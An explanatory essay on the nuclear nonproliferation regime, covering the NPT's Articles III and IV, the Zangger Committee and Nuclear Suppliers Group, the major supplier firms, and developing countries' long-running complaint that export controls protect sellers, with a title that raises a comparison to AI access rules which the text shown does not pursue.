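# Commercial advantages of nuclear supplier firms under the nonproliferation regime, and whether the same complaint applies to AI

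## How nuclear trade is regulated and who the sellers are

Nuclear supplier firms build reactors, enrich uranium, make reactor fuel and treat spent fuel for customers abroad. Most are wholly or partly owned by governments. What they may sell, and to whom, depends on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, on guidelines agreed by exporting governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and on each exporter's national law. Together these rules are known as the nonproliferation regime, which is meant to let countries buy nuclear power without buying the means to make a bomb. Because the regime affects which firms may sell what, importing countries have complained since the 1970s that it protects the sellers. Rules that sort countries into tiers of access to advanced AI may draw the same complaint.

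### From the mine to spent fuel

The nuclear business starts with uranium mining. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits in a reactor and releases energy; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Some reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural uranium. Most need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

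A conversion plant first turns uranium oxide from the mine into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant then feeds the gas into centrifuges. Each centrifuge is a vacuum tube containing a rotor, which in European machines is three to five metres tall and spins 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the centre holds a little more uranium-235. Each machine raises the concentration only slightly, so a plant links many of them in cascades.

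Enrichment firms usually sell a service rather than uranium. The customer, an electricity utility, supplies its own uranium and pays for the work of enriching it, measured in separative work units (SWU). Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235 takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in the waste. Leaving only 0.20% takes 8.9 SWU but a kilogram less natural uranium. A typical large reactor uses about 140,000 SWU a year.

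A fuel fabricator presses the enriched uranium into pellets and loads them into metal rods, which it bundles into assemblies made for a particular reactor design. After some years in the reactor the fuel is spent, and some of its uranium-238 has absorbed neutrons and become plutonium. The utility can store the spent fuel or send it to a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve it and separate out the plutonium and the leftover uranium, both of which can go into new fuel.

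Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, worry governments far more than the others because each can yield the explosive material for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can go into a bomb as well as into fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 5% for reactor fuel or about 90% for weapons. A tonne of natural uranium yields some 120 to 130 kilograms at reactor grade but only 5.6 kilograms at weapons grade, so the later stages have much less material to handle. By the standard formula for separative work, a plant that has brought uranium to 5% has already done roughly 70% of the work needed to reach 90%. A country with a working commercial enrichment plant is therefore closer to weapon material than the percentages suggest, and inspectors watch such plants closely.

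### What the treaty requires

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, text from the UN disarmament office, UNODA). The US, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the UK, France and China meet this definition. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

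Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article mentions reactors or fuel.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the rules for trade. Its first paragraph requires non-nuclear-weapon states, but not nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The second paragraph bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material concerned is under safeguards. The third paragraph,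 which importing countries often cite, requires that safeguards avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. It preserves every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes without discrimination", provided the party keeps to Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, or list any technology that a supplier must sell or may withhold.

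### The Zangger Committee and its trigger list

Article III was hard for exporters to apply from the time the treaty took effect, because nobody had defined "especially designed or prepared". A pump, for example, might serve a reactor or a chemical works. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, met informally in Vienna to settle what the phrase covered, in a committee chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They also wanted common export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the committee's own history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

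Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. It covers nuclear material, reactors and their equipment, and plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing and the production of heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Committee members supply these items to a country outside the NPT only if that country promises not to divert the material to explosives, accepts safeguards on what it receives, and requires the same terms when it re-exports. Members carry out the rules through their own export laws, and the committee's decisions have no force in international law. The committee now has 39 members, all parties to the NPT.

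The list had gaps because it followed Article III closely. As Argentina's ambassador to the UN explained in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), that article does not cover technology, such as reactor design information, or dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. France, a major exporter, had also stayed out of the NPT and did not want to be involved with a body tied to it.

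### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, India had extracted the plutonium by reprocessing spent fuel from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, and the reactor was not under safeguards. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The exporting governments were troubled that civil trade had contributed to a bomb in a case the treaty did not cover.

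The US invited the UK, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to talks, which began in London in 1975. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) reconstructs the talks largely from British archives. The seven countries quickly agreed on a list of goods and on most of the conditions for selling them, but disagreed about how much safeguards should cover. The US, the UK and Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection before it can import anything on the list. British officials estimated in September 1975 that four of the seven favoured this and that two more would follow if France did, but France refused. The guidelines that fifteen governments published through the IAEA in 1978 therefore required safeguards only on the exported goods and anything derived from them, so a buyer could still run other nuclear plants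 without inspection.

The negotiators were concerned with commerce as well as weapons. Stewart found that one of the UK's stated aims was to avoid needless burdens on the British nuclear industry. French officials said they would harmonise rules to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries" as each competed for orders. The worry was that any exporter could lose a sale to a competitor with laxer terms. Several governments also worried about looking like a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit competition among themselves, and this contributed to the decision to publish. In slides for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still listed "a level playing field" among the benefits of its work.

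After 1978 the group did not meet for more than a decade, until events in Iraq prompted it to resume. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme that relied partly on imported dual-use goods not covered by any control list. At Warsaw in 1992 the suppliers adopted separate guidelines for dual-use items and finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply to any non-nuclear-weapon state. France had by then changed its position, and joined the NPT the same year.

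Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) sets out the current general guidelines, which work roughly as follows. Before a supplier state authorises the export of an item on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state, the recipient should have full-scope safeguards in force. The recipient's government should formally assure the supplier that the goods will not be used in any nuclear explosive, physically protect them against theft, and ensure that anyone to whom it passes them gives the same assurances. Some re-exports, including those of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, also need the original supplier's consent. Even when a buyer meets every condition, the supplier should approve the sale only if it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. This provision, the "non-proliferation principle", dates from 1994 and rests on the supplier's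 own judgment.

Since the 1970s the suppliers have promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and since 2011 they have had a list of specific criteria that buyers must meet. The guidelines also let each supplier add its own conditions.

The NSG has no treaty, secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its papers. Its guidelines are not legally binding. It has grown from seven governments to 48 and takes every decision by consensus, so one member can block a change to the guidelines or the entry of a new member. A government that wants to join should be able to supply listed goods, have working export controls, and belong to and comply with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. In its account of itself, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group adds that most members lack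 a complete fuel cycle and import much of what they need, on the same terms as outsiders.

The group's members decide by consensus, but they have not followed a uniform practice. In 2008 they accepted an American initiative to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards condition, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. In return, India separated its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil plants under inspection and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. Earlier, Russia had sold fuel and equipment to India, and China had claimed the right to sell reactors to Pakistan. They invoked exceptions for reactor safety or for agreements made before the 1992 rule. Reitmann reports that other members objected that the exceptions did not apply, but the group has no means of enforcement.

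### Licences and bilateral agreements

Each nuclear export needs a licence from the exporter's national government. A firm that wants to sell a reactor vessel abroad, for example, applies to its own government, whose licensing officers check the buyer against the NSG conditions and any stricter national rules, usually after consulting other ministries. The other 47 governments do not vote on the application, but governments do tell one another about refusals, especially for dual-use goods. A government that receives a request another has already refused is expected to consult that government before approving it. Otherwise a buyer could go from one exporter to the next until one agreed.

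Large sales generally need an agreement between the two governments as well. The best-known kind is the American 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before significant nuclear exports to a country. It sets the safeguards and gives the US government a say over re-export and over the reprocessing of fuel that American exports helped produce. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, counted 25 such agreements covering 49 countries, besides those with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. They note that the agreements are also intended to serve American foreign and economic policy. A separate US regulation, Part 810, governs the export of nuclear know-how, including its onward transfer by the first recipient. Euratom has its own agreements with eight countries,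 including Kazakhstan, Japan and the US.

### The firms

Westinghouse is an American company, based in Pennsylvania, that designs reactors, chiefly the AP1000, and sells fuel and maintenance for them. Its owners are Canadian. The investment group Brookfield bought it from Japan's Toshiba after it went bankrupt in 2017, and has shared ownership with Cameco, a uranium miner, since 2023.

France's nuclear companies have changed names often. Areva, a state-controlled group formed in 2001, for some years sold nearly everything from uranium to reactors. The government broke it up because of heavy losses. The fuel business became Orano, which mines, converts and enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel. The French state owns about 90% of Orano, and two Japanese companies hold most of the rest. The reactor business returned to an older name, Framatome, and makes reactor components and fuel. EDF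 owns about four-fifths of Framatome, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries owns most of the rest. EDF, a utility wholly owned by the French state since 2023, runs France's reactors and sells the large EPR design abroad.

Rosatom is a Russian state corporation, and no Western firm now matches its range. It can offer a customer the reactor, the enriched fuel, a loan from the Russian state to pay for both and, in some contracts, the return of spent fuel to Russia. It also runs Russia's nuclear weapons plants. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), also state-owned, builds reactors and enriches uranium mainly for China's own programme. It has exported reactors to Pakistan and, according to the World Nuclear Association, is trying to sell enrichment services abroad.

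Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) is a listed utility in which the South Korean state holds a narrow majority, partly through a state bank. KEPCO led the group that built four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Its wholly owned subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) operates South Korea's nuclear reactors and in 2025 won a contract to build two reactors in the Czech Republic. Neither company enriches uranium, although KHNP has bought a small share in the Orano subsidiary that runs France's enrichment plant.

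Urenco sells uranium enrichment and does not build reactors. The UK, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the Treaty of Almelo, and its shares have been split equally among the three countries since 1971 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The British and Dutch governments own their thirds, and two utilities, RWE and E.ON, own the German third as of June 2026 (S&P Global Ratings, *Urenco Ltd*, 2026). All three governments supervise the company on nonproliferation matters, even though Germany's holds no shares. Urenco's plant in New Mexico required a further treaty with the US, in 1992, before it could be built.

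Most members of the NSG have no nuclear weapons. The group includes all five nuclear-weapon states and 43 other governments, none of which has nuclear weapons. Of Urenco's three home countries, only the UK has them. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the British government formally asked the company in June 2026 to support its effort to resume making reactor fuel for defence purposes. Germany and the Netherlands are non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, with all the inspection duties that entails, but Dutch and German shareholders own two-thirds of Urenco, one of the world's main enrichment firms. South Korea, which sells reactors, and Canada, home to the owners of Westinghouse, are also non-nuclear-weapon states.

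## The recipients' case that the rules protect the sellers

The exporting governments that met in London in 1975 did not invite their customers. Iran, which had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, took offence. Its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was negotiating to buy reactors from France and West Germany and wanted eight more from the US, and his government had asked the suppliers to consult their customers. In December 1975, a few weeks after one of the London meetings, Akbar Etemad, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, criticised the suppliers in an interview with the French newspaper *Le Monde*. He argued that their secrecy was self-defeating because countries excluded from the group would find nuclear weapons more tempting, and that the NPT, already in trouble, might not survive.

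### Iran's quarrel with the suppliers

Etemad objected to how the suppliers made their rules. Iran also feared depending on a single seller. Etemad passed over the Canadian Candu reactor because it seemed expensive, industry had less experience with it, and only Canada could have supplied it. Felci argues in *Beyond the NPT* that the Shah spread his orders among several countries deliberately to avoid relying too heavily on the Americans, and not only because talks with Washington had stalled.

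Those talks stalled over spent fuel. The National Security Archive (2009), a research institute in Washington, published declassified American papers on the negotiations. The US wanted the right to approve any reprocessing of fuel it had supplied, and preferred a plant owned jointly by several countries. Iranian officials answered that the NPT gave them a right to the whole fuel cycle, and Etemad said in 1977 that no country "has a right to dictate nuclear policy to another".

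The American papers give the Iranian complaint some support. Officials had an incentive to sell reactors because the economy was heading into recession. The State Department looked for terms strict enough to satisfy Congress but not so strict that the Shah would buy elsewhere. A policy study of December 1974 proposed the conference of exporters from which the NSG grew, arguing that the US should act with other exporters because it was losing its dominance in the market. The more natural reading of this argument is that the US could no longer stop a sale by refusing it alone, since the customer would go to France or West Germany, though a hostile reader could take it as a plan to protect market share.

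The papers also record why American officials distrusted Iran in particular. Defence officials observed that the reactors the Shah wanted would give Iran the capacity to produce hundreds of nuclear weapons. In June 1974 a journalist reported the Shah as saying that Iran would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt", which his officials quickly denied. The deputy head of the US embassy in Tehran thought Iran might dislike a shared reprocessing plant because it did not want foreigners watching. The two governments reached an agreement by the summer of 1978, but the Iranian revolution nullified it.

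### The Persepolis conference

The complaint reached a larger audience in April 1977. On 7 April President Jimmy Carter announced that the US would stop supporting plutonium processing and delay its own breeder reactor, a type that makes new fuel as it runs by turning uranium-238 into plutonium. He also said he would seek agreements to keep other countries from obtaining breeders and reprocessing plants. Within days some 500 scientists, officials and industry representatives from 41 countries were discussing the transfer of nuclear technology at Persepolis, in southern Iran.

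Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish head of the IAEA, said there that Carter's proposals violated Article IV of the NPT, and most of the delegates supported him, according to the Associated Press (1977). His charge carried weight because his agency carries out inspections under the treaty. But he overstated Article IV when he described it as ruling out any impediment to the flow of knowledge. Its parties promise only to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange".

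The delegates then adopted a resolution against Carter's policy. They argued that most countries saw nuclear power as their only route to energy independence, and that those without much uranium could achieve it only with breeder reactors. They said Carter's restrictions would not stop the spread of weapons and would weaken confidence in American promises to supply fuel in place of plutonium. They also said that while enrichment remained an American "monopoly", "the supply of enriched uranium is less secure than the supply of oil", a serious accusation less than four years after the oil embargo of 1973.

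The complaint was also somewhat out of date. During the same conference, an Iranian official told reporters that his country had arranged to buy enriched uranium over 16 years from the US, France and several other countries to avoid depending on one source. Delegates from France and West Germany, which both belonged to the suppliers' club, attacked Carter's proposals too. Both countries had contracts to lose, since France was selling a reprocessing plant to Pakistan and West Germany was resisting American pressure to cancel one for Brazil.

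### The argument from Article IV

The government that replaced the Shah in 1979 kept his legal argument, and many developing countries now make it together through the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of about 120 mostly developingountries. Members that have joined the NPT submit joint working papers at the treaty's review conferences, normally held every five years, and at preparatory meetings in between. *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, 2019) contains one of the fullest versions of the argument.

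The recipients' argument starts with the opening words of Article IV, under which nothing in the treaty may affect the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They argue that countries already had this right when they joined and gave up only weapons. The article makes the right subject to Articles I and II, which concern weapons.

Suppliers and recipients also disagree about the scope of the right. Suppliers call enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive" and treat them separately. The Non-Aligned group answers that the treaty contains no such category. The treaty requires safeguards on nuclear material and specialised equipment, and applies the same requirement to enrichment plants and reactors. On this reading, a country that accepts inspection may build every stage of the fuel cycle.

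The article's second paragraph adds a duty to facilitate exchange, which the group says developed countries in particular owe to developing ones. On this reading, a supplier that withholds equipment from a country in good standing is breaking a promise.

In *Safeguards* (2025), the group argues that inspections under Article III already provide the "credible assurances" that make trade possible. Once a country has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, the group reasons, suppliers have the guarantee the treaty entitles them to, and the treaty gives no basis for further restrictions. Article III itself says that safeguards must not hamper economic development. The group also holds that any new rules should come from negotiations open to every country. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, summarised the grievance by saying that wealthy exporters have been able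 since the early 1970s to decide for themselves what Article IV means and act on it.

The group hardened its position a little in its 2025 paper of the same title, adding that the wording of Article IV does not allow reinterpretation or conditions on peaceful use. Iran went further in its own paper, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), calling politically motivated restrictions a "clear and gross violation" of Article IV. It also cited the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which the parties agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

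That citation is legally useful because, under the rules of treaty interpretation, a later agreement among the parties about what a treaty means outranks the record of how they negotiated it. But respecting a country's decision to enrich uranium does not oblige anyone to sell it centrifuges. NSG members can also cite the 2010 document, because it encouraged governments to draw on "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when writing their export controls. They take this as an endorsement of the NSG's guidelines.

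The usual reply relies on the negotiating record. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, concedes that the right to peaceful use predates the treaty, and that the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful ends, as American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s. But he denies that anyone has a right to be sold the technology. Some governments proposed amendments that would have guaranteed access to fuel-cycle technology and obliged suppliers to provide fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The US also stated that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or compel a sale.

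Goodman, who spent 30 years at the US State Department, treats the American statements as authoritative because the US and the Soviet Union drafted the text together. A recipient could fairly answer that both drafters were exporters. Even so, the other governments knew when they signed that the amendments had failed. The stronger legal position is therefore that a country under full safeguards may build an enrichment plant, but no supplier has to provide it. Refusing such a country everything, including ordinary reactors and fuel, would be much harder to defend under a promise to facilitate exchange.

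The Non-Aligned papers differ from what the word "cartel" suggests in two ways. First, they do not oppose export controls as such. In 2019 the group wanted any new supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state to require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also wanted a total ban on nuclear help to countries outside the treaty, which is stricter than the suppliers' own rules. Second, the group mentions no company, price or particular order that a supplier turned down. It makes only the general commercial argument that restrictions "widen the gap between developed and developing countries".

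### Critics inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Some of the critics help write the rules. South Africa belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the NSG, and it regularly asks for balance between the treaty's aims. Maletta and colleagues report that Brazil and Argentina, when they chaired the NSG, both spoke of weighing non-proliferation against the effect on countries' "technological and industrial development". Brazil has also argued that technical cooperation should not be conditional on safety and security measures.

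Brazil's most concrete dispute concerns the additional protocol, an extra agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity. At the end of 2024, 142 of the 182 countries with full-scope safeguards had one in force. Some exporters want to require it for all new nuclear supply. Brazil refuses to sign, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on more burdens while those with them neglect their promise to disarm. It relies instead on a joint inspection system with Argentina, under an agreement that includes the IAEA.

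In 2011, the NSG made the additional protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative, apparently with Brazil and Argentina in mind. Egypt also objects when governments make the protocol a condition of cooperation, but it is outside the group and has no comparable arrangement. The comparison supports Etemad's original point, because the rule is milder for two countries that had a vote on it, although they still had to submit to each other's inspectors.

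Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* shows that South Africa and Argentina, along with China and Russia, also co-authored the suppliers' paper on export procedures from the Zangger Committee. The Non-Aligned group filed its paper on the "inalienable right" at the same meeting. Governments evidently see no contradiction in defending the basic trigger list while objecting to what the NSG has added to it.

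### China's resolutions

China brought the complaint to its largest recent audience by sponsoring three UN General Assembly resolutions on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses", which covered chemical and biological as well as nuclear technology. The 2021 resolution passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Support rose to 94 votes in 2022, with 28 abstentions, and to 105 in 2024, with 24 abstentions, while the number of votes against stayed at 53. Of the 27 votes gained between 2021 and 2024, 19 correspond to higher turnout and eight to fewer abstentions.

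China worked for this support. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, it and 53 African countries committed to backing the resolution. Saudi Arabia had earlier told the UN that it opposed agreements outside the NPT that obstruct developing countries' access to technology. Several NSG members, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus and South Africa, voted in favour every time. Brazil moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against.

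The demands became more modest as the votes increased. In 2022 China wanted talks on a universal system to replace the existing one, and the resolution called for export control groups to be "open to participation by all states". The 2024 resolution called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The language about individual governments became harsher over the same period. Restrictions "persist" in the first two resolutions but are "increasing" in the third, which also condemns unilateral coercive measures.

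China has belonged to the NSG since 2004 and exports reactors, so it is an unusual country to speak for the customers. Many governments and commentators think China's real target is the American restrictions on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, and the new language about unilateral measures fits that explanation better than a complaint about nuclear trade. A government might have voted for the resolutions because of sanctions, vaccines or relations with Beijing, so the votes are poor evidence of how many countries object to the nuclear rules in particular.

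China's conduct inside the NSG also fits badly with its requests for openness. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes how China became the main obstacle to India's entry. China says it objects because India has not joined the NPT, which is consistent with the Non-Aligned view that countries outside the treaty deserve no favours. Hibbs thinks rivalry is behind the objection, and suggests that China may also have considered that India hopes to compete with it in exporting nuclear equipment. While the group debated India's entry, China was preparing to export reactors to countries from Argentina to Kenya.

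If Hibbs is right, a closed club benefits whichever member can use its veto, and that member need not be Western. That would make the picture of rich Western sellers against poor buyers less accurate, but it would not help the buyers. Maletta and colleagues think much of the criticism should go to individual governments, since the NSG never votes on licences and keeps no list of banned countries.

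### What the 2026 Review Conference disputed

Before the NPT's members met in New York in April 2026, the US and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry asked the conference to declare that proliferation concerns "shall not, in any way, restrict" the right to any part of nuclear technology.

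In a statement on 4 May, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT (2026) repeated its claim to a full national fuel cycle and criticised "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It also raised two newer worries. It did not want small modular reactors, compact designs that makers hope to build largely in factories, to become a benchmark that put developing countries at a disadvantage or redefined their access to nuclear energy. It urged caution about fuel assurances, which would guarantee a country an outside supply of fuel. It had insisted in earlier papers that such schemes must leave countries free to make their own fuel.

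The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page final draft to a decision because he could see it would fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the US insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities.

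Delegates did not fight in the same way over peaceful uses in general. Flatoff and Kimball found broad support for the peaceful use of nuclear technology under safeguards. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the fourth revision of the draft still had a section on peaceful uses and that the biggest cuts came in the section on disarmament. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept that revision. Neither account lists export controls among the causes of the breakdown.

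Governments still disagreed about Article IV. Before the conference, Goodman had predicted that only wording taken from the treaty itself could win consensus, because some governments would reject any stated right to particular technologies and others would reject any stated limit. The complaint about suppliers has lasted for fifty years partly because diplomats can repeat Article IV to each other without settling what it requires. The claim was also awkward in 2026 because Iran was pressing it hardest, while many other delegations wanted the conference to criticise Iran's failures to comply with safeguards.

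### Scholars on hierarchy and profit

Historians and political theorists have made the accusation in broader terms than diplomats do. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), a history of American policy since the discovery of fission, takes its title from a phrase Indian officials used against the NPT. Maddock describes a hierarchy with the US at the top, its allies below and the postcolonial world shut out. He attributes it to American exceptionalism, faith in technology, and racial and gender stereotypes about who could be trusted with the bomb. Commercial interests appear in his history, but not as the main cause. If he is right, the hierarchy would have existed even if American reactor firms had gained nothing from it.

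In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), Shampa Biswas argues that the nonproliferation regime makes existing arsenals seem normal by concentrating on countries that might acquire weapons. She borrows Marx's idea of the fetish commodity, an object whose apparent power hides the labour and interests that produced it. She also asks who earns money from the nuclear industry and whom it harms, from uranium miners to people living near contaminated sites. She is mainly concerned with weapons and the industry around them. To show that the rules protect sellers, a critic would need evidence that export rules won a particular firm a contract, and the fact that companies profit from a nuclear order does not establish this.

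### Five separate claims

The complaint combines five claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. Recipient governments make some of these claims, while others come mainly from scholars and analysts.

1. Rights are unequal. Recipients make this claim constantly, and both Maddock and Biswas agree with it. The treaty's own text supports it, since only countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful activities. The Non-Aligned group wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards as well.

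2. The rules leave fewer sellers. The Persepolis delegates came close to this when they spoke of a monopoly. The Non-Aligned papers only imply it, by defending the right of developing countries to build a full fuel cycle and to trade with each other. A country that cannot enrich uranium cannot sell enrichment. When recipients call the NSG a "cartel", they usually mean that it refuses to sell, whereas an economist would mean that it limits competition and raises prices.

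3. Firms use the rules against rivals and customers. Recipients do not argue this in their treaty papers, which blame governments. Biswas's interest in who profits points towards it, but proof would have to come from the conduct of particular companies.

4. Exceptions follow commercial interest. Recipients often complain about exceptions, and Pakistan has long objected to the special treatment of India. They tend to blame politics and alliances. The commercial explanation comes from analysts such as Hibbs, who notes that the US, France and Russia all hoped to sell to India when they pressed for its 2008 exemption.

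5. The rules keep buyers dependent. This is the recipients' own claim, and among their oldest. It explains why Etemad avoided a reactor with one supplier, why the Persepolis delegates compared uranium with oil, and why the Non-Aligned group is still wary of fuel assurances. Its force depends on how often suppliers have actually cut buyers off.

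## The supplier governments' case that limits on supply prevent weapons

Exporting governments do not deny that their rules stop some sales. They argue that an enrichment or reprocessing plant differs from other industrial exports because its buyer can use it to make weapon material. They also argue that exporters competing for orders will not insist on safe terms unless they all do. One political scientist goes further, arguing that restraint among sellers is a main reason so few countries have the bomb.

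### The official argument

Recipients quote the opening words of Article IV, which affirm a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but suppliers point to the rest of the sentence, which ties that right to Articles I and II. Suppliers also cite Article III, which bans supply without safeguards, and Article I, which bans helping another country get a bomb "in any way". The US senator Abraham Ribicoff, in a 1976 article now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976) file, concluded that the treaty did not oblige suppliers "to do foolish things that will increase proliferation". This reasoning suits the US better than West Germany, Canada or Japan, because Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. The other exporters have to rely on Article III, which requires only safeguards.

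The Non-Aligned countries argue that safeguards are enough. Supplier governments respond that inspectors may discover too late that a country has diverted plutonium, and cannot take it back. Ribicoff cited experts who doubted that the IAEA could detect a diversion early enough to prevent a weapon if many countries ran their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. A country can also leave the NPT at three months' notice and keep whatever it bought as a member. Reactors carry less of this risk, since the plutonium stays inside highly radioactive spent fuel until somebody reprocesses it.

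The rest of the official case concerns competition. Suppose one exporter insists on inspecting all of a buyer's nuclear plants, while another asks to inspect only the reactor it sells. A buyer with something to hide will choose the second exporter. The strict exporter then loses the order without making anyone safer, because the buyer still gets its reactor. In March 1974, before India's test, a White House committee warned that members of the Zangger Committee might ignore their own trigger list for fear that France would undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). On this view, the suppliers need not be embarrassed by the Zangger Committee's wish for "fair commercial competition", because sellers who trust each other to follow the rules can follow them without fear of losing orders.

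Suppliers add that common conditions make trade predictable. Since 1978, buyers have been able to learn from the guidelines roughly what any exporter will require. The requirements are more predictable for reactors than for enrichment plants, since each supplier may add conditions or refuse a sale it distrusts.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's head, favoured common conditions but still objected to this discretion. He suggested that exporters should supply only countries that had joined the NPT or accepted safeguards on all their installations. In February 1976 a British minister promised Parliament to press that view in the suppliers' talks, as Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1976 vol 905 c1275* (1976) records. Fourteen months later, at Persepolis, Eklund attacked President Carter's restrictions. He wanted open trade with any country that met these strict conditions, while the suppliers wanted to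 keep discretion even then.

### What the sellers discussed in London

France came to the first London meeting in April 1975 only after US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments then agreed fairly easily on the basic conditions of sale.

*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* told Kissinger that the real differences were over enrichment and reprocessing. France did not object to multinational ownership of these plants, but it would not make their sale depend on inspection of everything else the buyer had. West Germany generally agreed with France. The other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter terms than France did. The least willing exporter therefore set the standard, as one would expect from the theory of undercutting.

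France also wanted commercial favours. It hoped to sell six to twelve power reactors to the Soviet Union, which required approval from COCOM, the committee through which Western governments controlled exports to communist countries. It asked the US to be more liberal in COCOM and to loosen the licensing terms that bound French companies using American designs. In a memorandum before the September 1975 meeting, Elliott and Lodal reminded Kissinger that the US had promised sympathy for these requests to secure French attendance, and that France would see any movement on them partly as its reward. This was plainly a trade bargain, though it would have let France sell more reactors.

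The negotiators also saw that a supplier with the right, under the new rules, to approve a buyer's later use or re-export of its goods might use that right to steer business to its own firms. *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023), an archive's summary of a confidential British record, describes a consensus at a working group in December 1975 that suppliers should not use the consent requirement for commercial advantage. The delegates probably agreed on this because some suppliers were tempted to do so. They created no means of enforcing the agreement, and fifteen governments discussed the purpose of supplier consent again when they met in April 1977, according to the catalogue entry for a State Department telegram (1977).

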